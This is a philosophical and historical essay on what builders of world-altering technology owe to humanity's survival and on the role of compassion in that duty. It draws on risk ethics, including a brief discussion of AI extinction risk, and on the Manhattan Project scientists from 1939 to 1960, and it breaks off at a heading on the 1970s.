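# What builders of world-altering technology owe to humanity's survival, and the place of compassion in that duty

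## The question and the terms it uses

The ethics of dangerous technology concerns what the makers of a technology owe to the people it could harm. One branch deals with transformative technology, which can change the living conditions of all humanity for better or worse. Examples are nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence. Physicists faced the question of what they owed in the 1940s when they built the first atomic bombs, biologists faced it in the 1970s when they learned to splice genes, and AI researchers face it now. In each period, some of them feared a disaster far beyond their laboratories and had to decide whether that fear gave them duties that other people did not have.

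Suppose a researcher leads a project that, if it succeeds, will cure diseases that would otherwise kill 100 million people. She thinks it has a 90% chance of succeeding and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive. No law forbids the work, and she is good at it. What special duty, if any, does she owe the rest of humanity?

People who think builders of world-altering technology have a duty to humanity's survival often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that builders owe more than other people do. The second is that they owe restraint, which means going beyond careful work and choosing to slow, limit, withhold or abandon work they could do, for the sake of others. The third is that compassion is essential to the duty, as its motive, as evidence for it or as its ground. A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. An engineer may agree that builders owe more than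 bystanders but think that excellent safety testing fulfills the duty. A strict moralist may demand restraint but think that feelings are irrelevant to the duty.

The difference between carefulness and restraint is easiest to see in virology. "Gain-of-function" experiments make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually so that scientists can learn how to fight it. A careful virologist does them under better containment and vaccinates the staff. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) also required such experiments to pass a test drawn from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of clinical research ethics. An experiment that endangers life must bring humanitarian benefits large enough to offset the risk, and safer methods must be unable to deliver those benefits. Even a flawlessly run experiment would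 fail this test if a safer method could deliver the same benefits.

Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, describes a geneticist who sees how to turn a virus that kills one person in ten into one that kills nine in ten. He argues that scientists should refuse to pursue a discovery whose only or most likely use is harmful, and that they have a duty at least not to spread sufficiently deadly knowledge. This rule fits the geneticist well but fits the researcher with the cure badly, since she estimates that her work will most likely do good.

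### Where a special responsibility comes from

A special responsibility is a duty that falls on some people more than on others because of what they know, cause, can do or gain. Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* is about governments, but it begins with an example about individuals, adapted from the political philosopher David Miller. A member of a mountaineering team is hurt and needs help getting down. If the injury is serious, the strongest climber should go with him because the injured man may need carrying. In that case, the duty comes from being able to help. If the injury is slight, his closest friend is the natural choice. If a teammate caused the injury, she may owe him the help as recompense.

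Knowledge, by contrast, changes how we judge a person for what they cause. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Douglas (2003) gives the example of someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. If he never thinks about how to control the fire, and it spreads to his neighbour's land, he has been negligent. If he knows the danger and lights it anyway, he has been reckless. Douglas adds that scientists can rarely plead ignorance, since they constantly discuss the implications of their work with one another. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for AI from human rights law. It holds that designers who go ahead despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility, and that being unable to predict the effects is no excuse. The researcher with the cure has thought about the risk, so she is not negligent. Whether she is reckless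 depends on whether the risk is reasonable. Douglas compares this to speeding through a city, which a driver can justify if there is an injured person in the car, but not if he is doing it for fun.

A professional role can add duties or, more rarely, remove them. Parents gain duties to their children and lose none of their others. A defence lawyer, on the other hand, need not report a client's past crimes, though the rest of us should. Douglas points out that this works only because the court system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Science has no such arrangement. Many choices with consequences for the public sit deep in a study's methods, where no outsider would notice them, so if scientists do not weigh those consequences nobody will. (The older view that science is morally neutral, and that only those who apply it answer for the results, is her target.)

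Profit is the least straightforward of the sources. Collins has in mind a person who benefits from someone else's misfortune, such as a shopkeeper whose trade doubles after a rival's shop burns down. The researcher would gain from success, but in the disaster she would die with everyone else. Her gain seems relevant because other people bear most of the risk she takes to achieve it. Koepsell makes a milder version of the point about scientists in general, arguing that they should consider what their work may do to the public because they depend largely on public money and trust.

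Collins holds that these sources add up. If the climber who caused the fall is also the injured man's sister and the strongest of the team, three modest reasons may together create a firm duty. Each reason's weight depends on how far it applies, and the burden of acting may matter too. A duty based only on ability could give way under a heavy burden sooner than one based on blame. On this view, the head of a laboratory, who causes the risk, knows about it, profits from it and can stop the work, owes a great deal. A junior engineer among a thousand may know as much, but she adds little to the risk and cannot stop the work alone. Such cases are one reason to consider the duties of groups. Politi (2024) argues in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science* that the duties to produce knowledge and to serve society can leave an individual scientist without guidance, but fit together when scientists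 hold them collectively.

Expert opinion on AI partly agrees with the philosophy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose median ratings put developers of general-purpose AI at 4 to 5 on a five-point scale of responsibility for nearly all of 24 risks. Governments and regulators scored about as high across most categories. But the survey's definition of responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so we cannot tell from the ratings which of these the experts had in mind.

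### Risk and its arithmetic

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar definition, extinction or a permanent reduction of human potential. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 0.01% from a natural pandemic and 3% from an engineered one. These are his personal judgments, with no record of past extinctions to support them. If they are even roughly right, most of the existential risk from pandemics comes from engineered ones.

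Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver carrying a family who reaches a canal bridge as it begins to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. A driver who jumped without asking would have imposed a risk on the family even if the car landed safely.

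Häggström compares this with the decision that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, then faced over whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He lists three differences: nobody can reliably estimate the probability that the AI model would cause a catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all three oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver. The second seems less clear than he allows, because the benefits are also much greater. The driver would save his family only five minutes, while many millions of people would use the AI model.

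Analysts often compare dangers of different sizes by expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Häggström calculates that a product with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has an expected toll of 8,000. Health economists reason in the same way. *Pandemic risk* uses expected losses to compare a severe influenza pandemic with the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, because the pandemic might kill 2,500 times as many people but is much less likely in any given year.

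If the researcher with the cure goes ahead, the expected result is 8 million deaths (a thousandth of 8 billion) and 90 million lives saved (nine-tenths of 100 million). By this measure, she should do it.

There are good reasons to hesitate before basing a decision on the sum. Its inputs may be close to guesswork. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that Lipsitch and a colleague, Thomas Inglesby, estimated that a laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They put the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year, using the higher probability for both ends of the range; with the lower one, the range would start at 200. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose team had made a bird flu strain that passed between ferrets through the air, allowed for his own laboratory's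 special precautions and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Even at 1.4 billion deaths, that is about 0.04 expected deaths a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed his figure. Benefits are even harder to count, as Selgelid notes, and without an estimate of lives saved, the expected deaths can't be weighed against the benefits.

A second worry would remain even if the figures were good. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration. Decision theorists have never agreed on when to trust such calculations. Häggström gives his figure of 8,000 very serious weight but declines to call the risk forbidden on that basis alone.

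### Harming people and failing to help them

The sum also counts a death the researcher causes the same as a death she fails to prevent. If she stops, people will die of diseases she might have cured, but if she continues and the worst happens, she will have killed people who were in no danger from those diseases. Many moral traditions hold that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, though consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, disagree.

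The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the standard attack on the distinction, which James Rachels made in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two men and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the example doesn't test the distinction, which he thought was about how much it takes to justify an act. It takes far stronger reasons to justify killing someone than leaving him unsaved, and this can be true even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save are equally wicked.

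If Quinn is right, the researcher needs more than a favourable balance of lives. How much more is hard to say, because we judge similar cases differently. Most people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. But Frances Kamm describes a driver who can get five people to hospital in time for a life-saving anti-venom only by driving over a healthy person in the road, and it seems clear that he may not do so. She adds that if there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone, which would be odd if killing were morally equivalent to letting die. The researcher's critics will compare her to the driver, though she can claim to be more like the bystander.

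Two complications apply particularly to builders. First, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that since almost anything we do may cause harm in the distant future, a strict rule against harming would leave us paralysed. Their argument concerns harms that nobody can foresee, but the researcher does foresee the harm from her work. Second, a machine or a later user may come between the builder and the harm. Fiona Woollard holds that whether designers of machines then count as doing harm or allowing it depends partly on norms that society has not yet settled.

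### Compassion, empathy and care

Compassion is concern at another's suffering or danger, joined to a wish to relieve or prevent it. *Cultivating Compassion and Reducing Stress and Mental Ill-Health in Employees* cites a review that breaks compassion into five elements: recognising suffering, feeling concern for the sufferer, understanding that suffering is universal, tolerating the discomfort this brings, and being motivated to act. Empathy is feeling what another person feels, and it can occur without any wish to help. Empathy with someone in pain can turn into distress of one's own and eventually into fatigue. Care is wider than either because it doesn't require suffering, as when a parent cares for a happy child. *Functional Polymorphisms in Oxytocin and Dopamine Pathway Genes* gives an evolutionary account in which compassion grew out of the motive to care for offspring, kin and members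 of one's own group.

The definition's treatment of prevention and sacrifice matters for builders. Nobody is yet suffering from the researcher's project, so if compassion responded only to present suffering, it would give her strong reason to help the patients waiting for the cure but no reason to guard against the project's dangers. On sacrifice, *Exploration of Osteopathic Medical Students’ Reflections on Humanism* found that altruism involved personal sacrifice but compassion did not necessarily do so. Restraint usually requires some sacrifice, and a builder might feel real compassion and still not make that sacrifice.

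Scholars use the word "compassion" in different ways. The psychologist Paul Bloom recommends compassion over empathy as a guide to moral action. *Empathy and its discontents* objects that he defines empathy consistently but not compassion, which he describes at one point as a desire that others do well and at another as a more distant kindness and concern. Unless compassion has a fixed meaning, it is hard to tell whether it is the better guide.

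Compassion might be the motive for the duty, which gets the researcher to stop when an argument would leave her unmoved. It might be evidence, since her unease at the thought of billions of deaths may alert her to something the expected-deaths sum leaves out. Or it might be the ground of the duty, the reason she has one at all. This last claim is much the strongest, but it is awkward, because if her duty rests on her own compassion, a colleague who feels none owes nothing. Someone who wants to avoid that result can say that the duty rests on what a compassionate person would feel, or that it rests on the danger to others and compassion only helps people see it.

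### Whom extinction would wrong

Everyone alive at the time of the disaster would have a complaint against the researcher. It is less obvious whether preventing all later generations from existing would be a further wrong. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, addresses this question for AI and sets out three main positions. They depend on a distinction between Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, and Being Extinct, the state afterwards.

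A thought experiment shows how the positions differ. One world has 11 billion people and another has 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the first world and none in the second. On the equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and a person who caused both would have done nothing worse in the second world than in the first. On this view, only Going Extinct can be bad, because nobody is left to suffer from Being Extinct. So if everybody freely chose to have no children and humanity died out peacefully, nothing bad would necessarily have happened.

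On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because it prevents whatever happiness, art and discovery the future would have held. For those who expect a long and good future, this loss is far greater than that of the deaths. A further-loss theorist need not claim that people who never exist are victims, because the loss can be impersonal, meaning that the world contains less good than it might have. The remaining position, pro-extinctionism, holds that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

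The choice between the first two positions can reverse the result of the researcher's calculation. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he describes as conservative, that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them all amounts to 10 trillion expected deaths, far more than the 90 million lives she hopes to save. The risk therefore outweighs the benefit unless her project also makes some other route to extinction less likely. Häggström has come to regard this argument as an impractical detour. He thinks that if a technology may soon kill everyone now alive, that is reason enough to act without arguing about people a million years away, and an equivalence theorist can fully agree.

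A permanent loss of control also counts as an existential catastrophe, but it differs from extinction because humanity would survive it, perhaps for a very long time. People would go on being born into a world that earlier builders had put beyond their power to change. Those people would exist, so if their lives went badly, someone would have been harmed.

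## The atomic scientists, 1939 to 1960

Physicists realised that an atomic bomb might be possible before any government had asked them for one. At the end of 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Friedrich Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, a process they called fission. This gave the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard what his earlier idea of a nuclear chain reaction had lacked. If each nucleus that split released two or three neutrons, and those split more nuclei, the energy would grow exponentially. According to Nagamiya's *The Atomic Bomb* (2026), Szilard had the idea in 1933 while crossing Russell Square in London, and filed a patent the next year. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

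### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In early 1939 nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, but several laboratories could find out. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted them to keep the answer from Nazi Germany. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and that American physicists were discussing whether to hold back their results. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, thought the worry far-fetched. In Szilard's recollection, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi how remote the possibility was, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

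Fermi eventually agreed to delay publishing, but Joliot did not. His team reported in March that fission released extra neutrons. When Szilard's allies cabled to ask for silence, Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish. He wanted to be first, but he also had other reasons. An American news service had already mentioned the neutrons, and a private appeal from a few physicists in New York could not bind anyone else. On 22 April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). Two days later, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office that uranium might yield an explosive far more powerful than any known.

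Szilard's secrecy plan needed every capable laboratory to agree, so a single refusal ended it. Secrecy worked better once the war had divided the laboratories between two sides. In 1940 Fermi found that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard got him to withhold the result. In Germany Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead, and historians disagree about how much this delayed it.

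By then Szilard was also urging his own side to build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, warning that Germany might make such a bomb. The same fear that had led him to ask physicists for silence six months earlier now led him to ask a government for a research programme. Nagamiya dates the first American government funding to that October, when a new committee set aside $6,000 for uranium and graphite.

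### Leaving the project and staying on

Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated in March 1940 that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that fissions readily, would make a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. They warned that Britain might not want to use it because it would kill so many civilians. They still wanted work to start, because they thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another.

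Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whose wife died in the Holocaust, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, with this argument in mind. In his 1985 memoir, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and he asked to leave. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets, but he discredited it. He left on Christmas Eve, having promised not to tell his colleagues why, and he kept the promise, so his example could not influence them. He is generally thought to be the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds before the bomb was finished.

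Rotblat believed that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Among those who did have scruples, he thought the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some feared for their careers, and others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. His account of their motives needs some caution, because he was writing forty years later about people with whom he had been unable to discuss his decision. But many surely did hope to save soldiers. That was a compassionate reason to finish the bomb, though compassion for the people of Japanese cities was also a reason to stop, or at least to limit how the army used it.

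By 1945, physicists in Chicago had finished most of their work on the bomb and had more time to think about what would follow. James Franck, a German émigré and Nobel laureate, chaired a seven-member committee there, which included Szilard. The Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945, advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, mostly for prudential reasons. It argued that the United States could not stay ahead for more than a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts, and that its crowded cities would make it especially vulnerable in an arms race. The report also held that only international control could prevent such a race, and that a country that had used the bomb without warning would struggle to win the trust that control required. The committee proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from the United Nations.

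Franck and his colleagues also said they were speaking out because they knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not. They thought scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for the use of their discoveries, because the danger was so much greater than before. Their special responsibility came mainly from their knowledge, and it required them to warn others.

On 16 June a panel of four senior physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, gave the government the opposite advice. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. That disclaimer is odd in a recommendation on how to use the bomb, but it makes a serious point, since a physicist can know how a weapon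 works without knowing when an enemy will surrender.

Scientists at Chicago were divided over how to use the bomb. In a July poll of 150 of them, 15% wanted it used in whatever way was most effective militarily, and 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 26% chose a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, 11% a public demonstration with no military use, and 2% preferred to keep the weapon secret and not use it in the war. The largest group is hard to classify, because a "military demonstration" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a city. About 70 people signed a petition by Szilard against using the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender, but it seems never to have reached President Truman. In August the two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people.

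Nearly all of these protests concerned the use of the bomb, which the protesters had helped to build. Few of the protesters proposed to stop building it.

### Would the air catch fire?

One possible danger threatened everyone on Earth, and the physicists dealt with it among themselves. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*, trace the fear to a 1942 meeting at Berkeley, where Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might set off a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of a fission explosion to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He wondered whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. If it did, each reaction would heat the surrounding air and cause more, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

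Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, did the calculations. In a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Bethe recalled that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and had soon convinced the others.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion. They asked whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst case. They supposed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they came into contact, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, about a tenth of the energy from the fission of a uranium nucleus. They compared this gain with the energy that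 electrons radiate when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and can't heat more nitrogen.

The air could keep burning only if the ratio of energy lost to energy gained fell below 1. The lowest ratio calculated was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb of the time heated the surrounding air to about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star.

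The safety factor of 1.6 already included the physicists' pessimistic assumptions and left out other obstacles, though the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan prints, notes that they found it a little uncomfortable. In a large fireball, hot electrons also pass energy to the light around them, which raises the losses further. The fireball would have to be large because the energetic particles from a nitrogen reaction travel about 57 metres through air, and a bomb would need to heat a ball of at least that radius before the particles could keep the reaction going. That would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, compared with about one kilogram in the Trinity bomb.

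Konopinski and his colleagues still did not rule out that some less simple kind of burning, which their model did not cover, might sustain itself. They also left open the possibility that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might spread catastrophic radioactive contamination around the world. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

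Later physicists did that work. In 1951 Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the problem from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. After the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in print, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported new computer calculations from the Livermore weapons laboratory. Even with a 375-megaton explosion and reaction rates well above the measured ones, the reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In a model sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the reactions added 0.006%. Batzel called ignition of the air or sea "completely impossible".

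So there was no danger of igniting the atmosphere. The moral question is what the physicists were entitled to believe in July 1945, and the accounts differ. Bethe insisted in 1991 that he had been absolutely certain it would not ignite, but Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the earlier concern. At the Trinity test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, saw a flash so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought it had.

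### Where "three in a million" comes from

The famous figure for the risk comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance that a bomb would vaporise the world below three in a million. Horgan writes that Compton calculated the odds as "slightly less" than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck's own wording suggests how the two versions arose, because it gives three in one million as the limit and "slightly less" as the result.

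Probably nobody ever calculated such odds. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared rates of energy gain and loss, and nobody can turn a ratio of 1.6 into odds without judging how wrong the inputs might be. Bethe, who made the first calculation, thought there was no chance. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no such number in its account of the episode. He wrote there that the bombs must never be made unless Oppenheimer's team reached a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Most likely, Compton or Buck later put a number on a standard that had originally been "we must be sure". By 2000 Bill Joy, the computer scientist who called for giving up some dangerous research, was repeating the number as the result of a revised calculation.

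If the figure of three in a million was right, the expected deaths among the roughly 2.4 billion people then alive were about 7,200, close to the 8,000 that Häggström calculates for a hypothetical AI product. (Horgan's version of the figure gives 800.) The Second World War killed an average of around 30,000 people a day, so it killed 7,200 in about six hours. Anyone who compared only expected deaths, and believed the bomb would end the war even a day sooner, should have gone ahead.

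Compton's stated principle leads to a different answer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints his view that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out a risk of three in a million, or of one in a billion. If Buck reported him correctly, he also set a limit that broke this absolute principle. People often make such exceptions when a principle would otherwise forbid everything, but he could have defended the limit more easily if he had admitted that he was trading one danger against another.

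A figure this small can also be no more reliable than the physicist's confidence that he has overlooked nothing. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers at Los Alamos had failed to allow for a reaction in one form of lithium. The margin against igniting the air was vastly wider than that error, so the physicists were right to feel safe. But they had no way of knowing that their chance of a fundamental mistake was below three in a million. They also did not ask anyone outside the project to accept the risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, concluded in *The Doomsday Machine* that there was no evidence they had even raised it with civilian leaders.

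### Knowledge, refusal and responsibility

Oppenheimer defended the work to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945. He acknowledged that people had joined for many reasons, including fear of a German bomb, hope of shortening the war, curiosity and a sense of adventure. But he thought the underlying reason was what he called an organic necessity: "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." He argued that scientists believe it is good to learn how the world works and to give mankind more power over it, and that they must be willing to take the consequences.

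Oppenheimer's argument is a better defence of research than of the bomb. Physicists already knew about fission in 1939, and Los Alamos mostly worked out how to make it explode. Even if knowledge is good in itself, it may matter less than the lives lost because of it. Saying that scientists "cannot stop" explains their conduct but leaves open whether they should have tried. But Oppenheimer didn't claim that scientists were free of obligations. He ended the speech by telling his audience that their deepest bonds were to their fellow men.

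Two years later, in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that "the physicists have known sin", and that they could not lose this knowledge. He also spoke of their intimate responsibility for suggesting, supporting and in large part achieving atomic weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier speech, since people do not usually call something a sin if they think it was good and unavoidable. He may have meant that physicists had done something terrible for sufficient reasons and should not feel innocent afterwards. Some colleagues disliked the remark. Lawrence said that physics had never caused him to know sin, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that people sometimes confess to a sin in order to take credit for it.

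Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought the consequences of sharing knowledge were a reason to stop sharing it. An engineer at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that the missiles would kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and protect nobody at home. He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he believed he had to take responsibility for whom he told.

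Wiener knew that the engineer could get the paper elsewhere with some effort, and he called his refusal a protest "pro forma". Its practical value came from the publicity and from his promise not to publish future work that irresponsible militarists could use to do damage. A critic could fairly ask who had made Wiener the judge of which militarists were irresponsible. He would probably have replied that no one had chosen the engineer's employers to judge it either, and that refusing to help gave him much less power than his help would have given them.

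Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1946, rejected the idea that scientists had a special duty for how their discoveries were used. In *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947), he argued that society was unfairly burdening scientists merely because they were able to bear it. By the same reasoning, he said, a miner of iron ore would have to answer for everything people did with steel. If Bridgman had to make sure his discoveries had only good uses, he would spend his life trying to forecast those uses and lobbying in Washington to control them. He said he had no talent for either and would have to give up science. He thought society should use its own means of controlling inventions.

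Bridgman's argument seems right as an objection to a duty to control every later use of a discovery. He spent his career studying matter under high pressure and couldn't have predicted everything that might come of it. The argument works less well for the physicists at Los Alamos, who already knew what a bomb was for. His reliance on society's controls is also open to Douglas's objection that somebody else must actually have the job of controlling the risks. During the war nobody outside the project could do that job, because nobody outside was allowed to know of the bomb's risks.

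Bridgman's conduct was more scrupulous than his theory required. In 1939 he closed his laboratory to citizens of totalitarian states. In March 1946, before an underwater atomic test, he wrote to Bethe that he was ignorant of nuclear physics but that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of igniting the sea looked "exceedingly weak". He worried less about the ignition itself than that the public would turn against science if it learned how casually physicists had dismissed the possibility. He seems to have objected to society demanding restraint from scientists, but not to restraint they chose themselves.

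In October 1949 a committee chaired by Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In a separate statement, Fermi and Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Fermi then helped with the calculations, as did Bethe, who had publicly opposed the weapon. Bethe hoped at first to prove it impossible, and later explained that someone else would have done the work if he had not. Both men thought they could object to the weapon on moral grounds and still work on it once their government had decided to build it.

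C. P. Snow called this kind of slide a "moral escalator" in his 1960 lecture *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He respected the scientists who had built the bomb out of fear that the Nazis would get one, and thought that only an unlimited pacifist could have done otherwise. But he argued that scientists have to question, and that these physicists had become soldiers without uniform, who have to obey, and so gradually stopped questioning. Snow, a former scientist turned novelist, had felt the same thing happen to him during his 20 years as a British official: "I was losing the power to say no." His account is a better explanation than wickedness or indifference for why scientists stayed after the German threat had gone.

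Like Douglas, Snow argued against the doctrine that science is morally neutral. His first argument is that science depends on truthfulness, which is a moral discipline. That is true, but it gives his view only weak support, because a chemist can report his results honestly while making poison gas. Snow admitted that he found it hard to give a rationale for what he believed.

Snow's argument from knowledge is stronger. Scientists knew from their own experience that making plutonium was fairly easy and that a dozen or more countries could arm themselves within about six years. They also knew from probability that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. Politicians knew this only at second hand. Snow concluded that scientists had a different kind of responsibility from other citizens. He thought they had to say what they knew, even if it made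 them unpopular in their own countries.

Snow's example of the duty shows how easily it can go wrong. Without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, he said, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would be going off within ten. He called this a certainty. China did test a bomb in 1964, but no country has used one in war since 1945, and none has exploded by accident. One could say in Snow's defence that governments did act, with a partial test ban in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and that a warning people heed will often look mistaken afterwards. Still, he claimed the same authority for his forecast of how governments would behave as for his physics, and only the physics was sound. Oppenheimer's panel had been right to distinguish the two kinds of knowledge.

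Snow brings compassion into his lecture when he discusses hunger. He compares the rich countries to people eating in a comfortable restaurant while the hungry look up at them from the pavement. He argues that because scientists know the means exist to let half the world eat enough and live as long as the rich do, they have a duty to say so and to press for this use of science, as well as to warn against its harmful use.

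### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 spread radioactive fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The test alarmed the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who drafted a statement on the danger of hydrogen bombs. Einstein agreed to sign it in the last days of his life, and Russell released it in London on 9 July 1955. The eleven signatories included Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos; Joliot, who had refused to keep fission secret; and Bridgman, who had denied that scientists owed society anything special.

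Bridgman could sign without contradicting himself, because the signatories assigned builders no special duty. They said they were speaking as members of the human species, "whose continued existence is in doubt". They reported that, among experts, "the men who know most are the most gloomy", but they asked nothing in particular of the scientists then designing hydrogen bombs. They demanded that governments give up war, because any future world war would certainly involve nuclear weapons and no government could achieve its aims by fighting one.

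Much of the text, like that last point, appeals to self-interest. Russell thought people found it hard to care about "a dimly apprehended humanity", so he told them the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. He described how they would die, a minority at once and most through a slow torture of disease. This gives readers reason to fear for themselves, and it could also move them to pity. He also wrote of the continual progress in happiness, knowledge and wisdom that a war would cut off, a loss beyond the deaths themselves.

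The manifesto's most famous line is "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest." With it, Russell also asked readers to put aside the loyalties that made some deaths matter more to them than others. A purely selfish reader who expected his own side to survive would have no reason to do this. Someone who took the line seriously would count the deaths of Russians and Americans alike, which is compassion, or at least requires it. Russell thus used self-interest to make the danger vivid and compassion to extend concern to the enemy.

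Self-interest might be enough to persuade governments, since a war would destroy them too. It is much less likely to restrain an individual builder. Suppose that a physicist's work on the hydrogen bomb raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million. His own chance of dying would rise by only one in a million, which he might accept for an interesting job. But about 2.7 billion people were alive in 1955, so the same increase meant roughly 2,700 expected deaths. He would have a strong reason to stop only if he cared about those other people.

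## The 1970s: duties to future people, a research moratorium, and whether refusing matters

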